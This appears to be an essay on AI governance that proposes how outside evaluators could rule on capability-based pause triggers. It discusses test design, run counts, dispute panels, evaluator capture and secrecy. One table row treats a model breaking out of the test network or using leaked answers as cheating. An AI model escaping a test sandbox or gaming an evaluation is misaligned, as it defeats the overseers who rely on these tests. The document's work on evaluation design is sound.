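| OpenAI's four assessors | Report within an agreed scope, with different limits on each | Nothing in the announced terms requires a halt |
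| Auditor under the White House accord | Report to the board committee on whether controls work | The committee must see that problems are fixed, but no particular result requires a halt |

So in each case the outsider may report but may not make a binding decision that a trigger has been met. Reporting can still put pressure on a developer, especially when METR can publish without permission. This works much like the voluntary version of coordinated pausing, but with better-informed critics. thezvi raises the same doubt about Amodei's proposals for legislation, asking who would decide whether a risk report was good enough and what would make the audits enforceable.

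METR now works with both companies, as the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett had in mind would. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR staff on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. A shared auditor would need an explicit right to tell one developer that another's model had met the trigger.

### Writing the decision down

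Developers would be less alarmed by an outsider with the power to halt development if the outsider had few questions to decide. Suppose several developers want a cyber trigger based on a simulated company network like the AI Security Institute's. The table shows one possible agreement, using invented figures.

| Part of the rule | Example | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A named type of network attack, with a version that no developer has seen | Training a model on the answers |
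| Harness | The best one the developer uses in its products or research | A low score caused by poor tools |
| Number of runs | 80 attempts, each with the same token limit | A result that depends on luck |
| Score | Halt if the model completes 32 or more | Arguments about near misses |
| Cheating | Breaking out of the test network counts as a success; the evaluator repeats any run in which the model finds leaked answers | Disputes like the one over the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol |
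| Who rules on doubt | A panel of three evaluators, chosen beforehand, within 14 days | Developers interpreting their own results |
| Default | Training and release stop until the panel rules, even if it misses the deadline | Gaining time by prolonging the argument |
| Resumption | With safeguards on, the model completes no more than 4 of 80 attempts, and the panel confirms that its weights are secure | A pause that never ends, or ends when the developer likes |
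| Replacement | The test expires after six months, and a new one applies only to models whose training has not begun | Changing the rule to suit a result |

The number of runs affects who will sign. With 80 independent attempts and a halt triggered by 32 or more successes, a model with a true success rate of 50% would avoid triggering it only about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% would trigger it about 4% of the time. Both errors are much rarer than in the earlier example with ten attempts. Developer B refused to sign when false alarms added 20 percentage points to the chance of a warning. If they add only 4 points, B's conditional risk after a warning is about 2.2%, which is above its 1% cut-off, so B signs.

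The panel would decide only whether the runs were valid, whether the harness was good enough and how the rules on cheating apply. It would not have to decide how dangerous the capability is, since the developers settled that when they agreed on the score. If the loss from a year-long halt is 1 unit, the loss from a 14-day stop while the panel deliberates would be about 0.04 units, so a sceptic could tolerate an occasional mistake.

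A rule also needs protection against later changes. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached its third safety level, it would define the fourth, including tests for its warning signs. It revised the policy in October 2024 and released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without those detailed tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The change may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, but Anthropic was still able to rewrite a promise meant to bind it.

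Replacing a test would be easier if developers ran the old and new versions on the same older models, much as the 1988 measurements linked two ways of estimating yield. If models near the old line typically completed 40% of the old attacks and 25% of the new ones, the new line would start at 25%. If the parties still could not agree, each could propose a test and a score, and the panel would have to choose one of the two unaltered, which would give each side a reason to propose something moderate.

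### Objections to handing over the decision

An evaluator may become too friendly with the company it judges, because developers choose their evaluators and the evaluators need continued access. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn of financial incentives and conflicts of interest among private evaluators, and of bias even when they act in good faith. Anthropic says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. A developer could still shop around for a favorable result. If each evaluator had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that could hire three and rely on whichever cleared it would raise the chance to about 14%, assuming their errors were independent. To prevent this, a common fund could pay the evaluators, and the agreement could assign them before anyone sees a result. A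 public regulator would be more accountable, but Alaga and Schuett note that companies can capture regulators too, or that a government may expect regulators not to enforce the rule.

Access is a more immediate problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will miss whatever they have no time to read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

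Six people might be enough to run one agreed test, which is a much smaller job than auditing a company. But they would still have to confirm that the developer had handed over its most capable model and best harness. This would require access to training records and the freedom to talk to staff in private, which METR proposed in October as a condition for embedded evaluations. Refusing either could count as meeting the trigger, so that a developer couldn't avoid a halt by withholding evidence.

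Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since details of a model's design are valuable to competitors and a published cyber test could help attackers. CNA notes that before the October agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A ruling on a trigger is easier to publish than a full report, since the evaluator only has to announce whether the model completed 32 attempts. Outsiders would have to take the result on trust, so a second evaluator could repeat the test under the same confidentiality terms. Developers would still need to let the evaluator warn their rivals, which they might resist more than publication because it would show exactly how far they had got.

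Tests also become outdated. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) said that it was becoming harder to build tasks that models fail, and suggested that some triggers might have to rely on how people use a model or on incident reports. He also wanted outsiders to scrutinise how companies interpret their results, because a long report is of little use if nobody with technical knowledge reads it. A six-month expiry date would limit the damage from an outdated test only if someone could build a better one in time.

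Shared testing has worked in other industries. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has run standardised crash tests on new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily, and the post suggests that AI companies could send their private tests to independent organisations, which would run them on every company's models. The comparison is weaker for a pause trigger, because a good crash rating helps to sell a car, while a high score on a dangerous capability would stop a developer from selling its model. Developers might volunteer for tests that make their models look good, but they will probably accept a binding test for dangerous capabilities only if their rivals must take it too.
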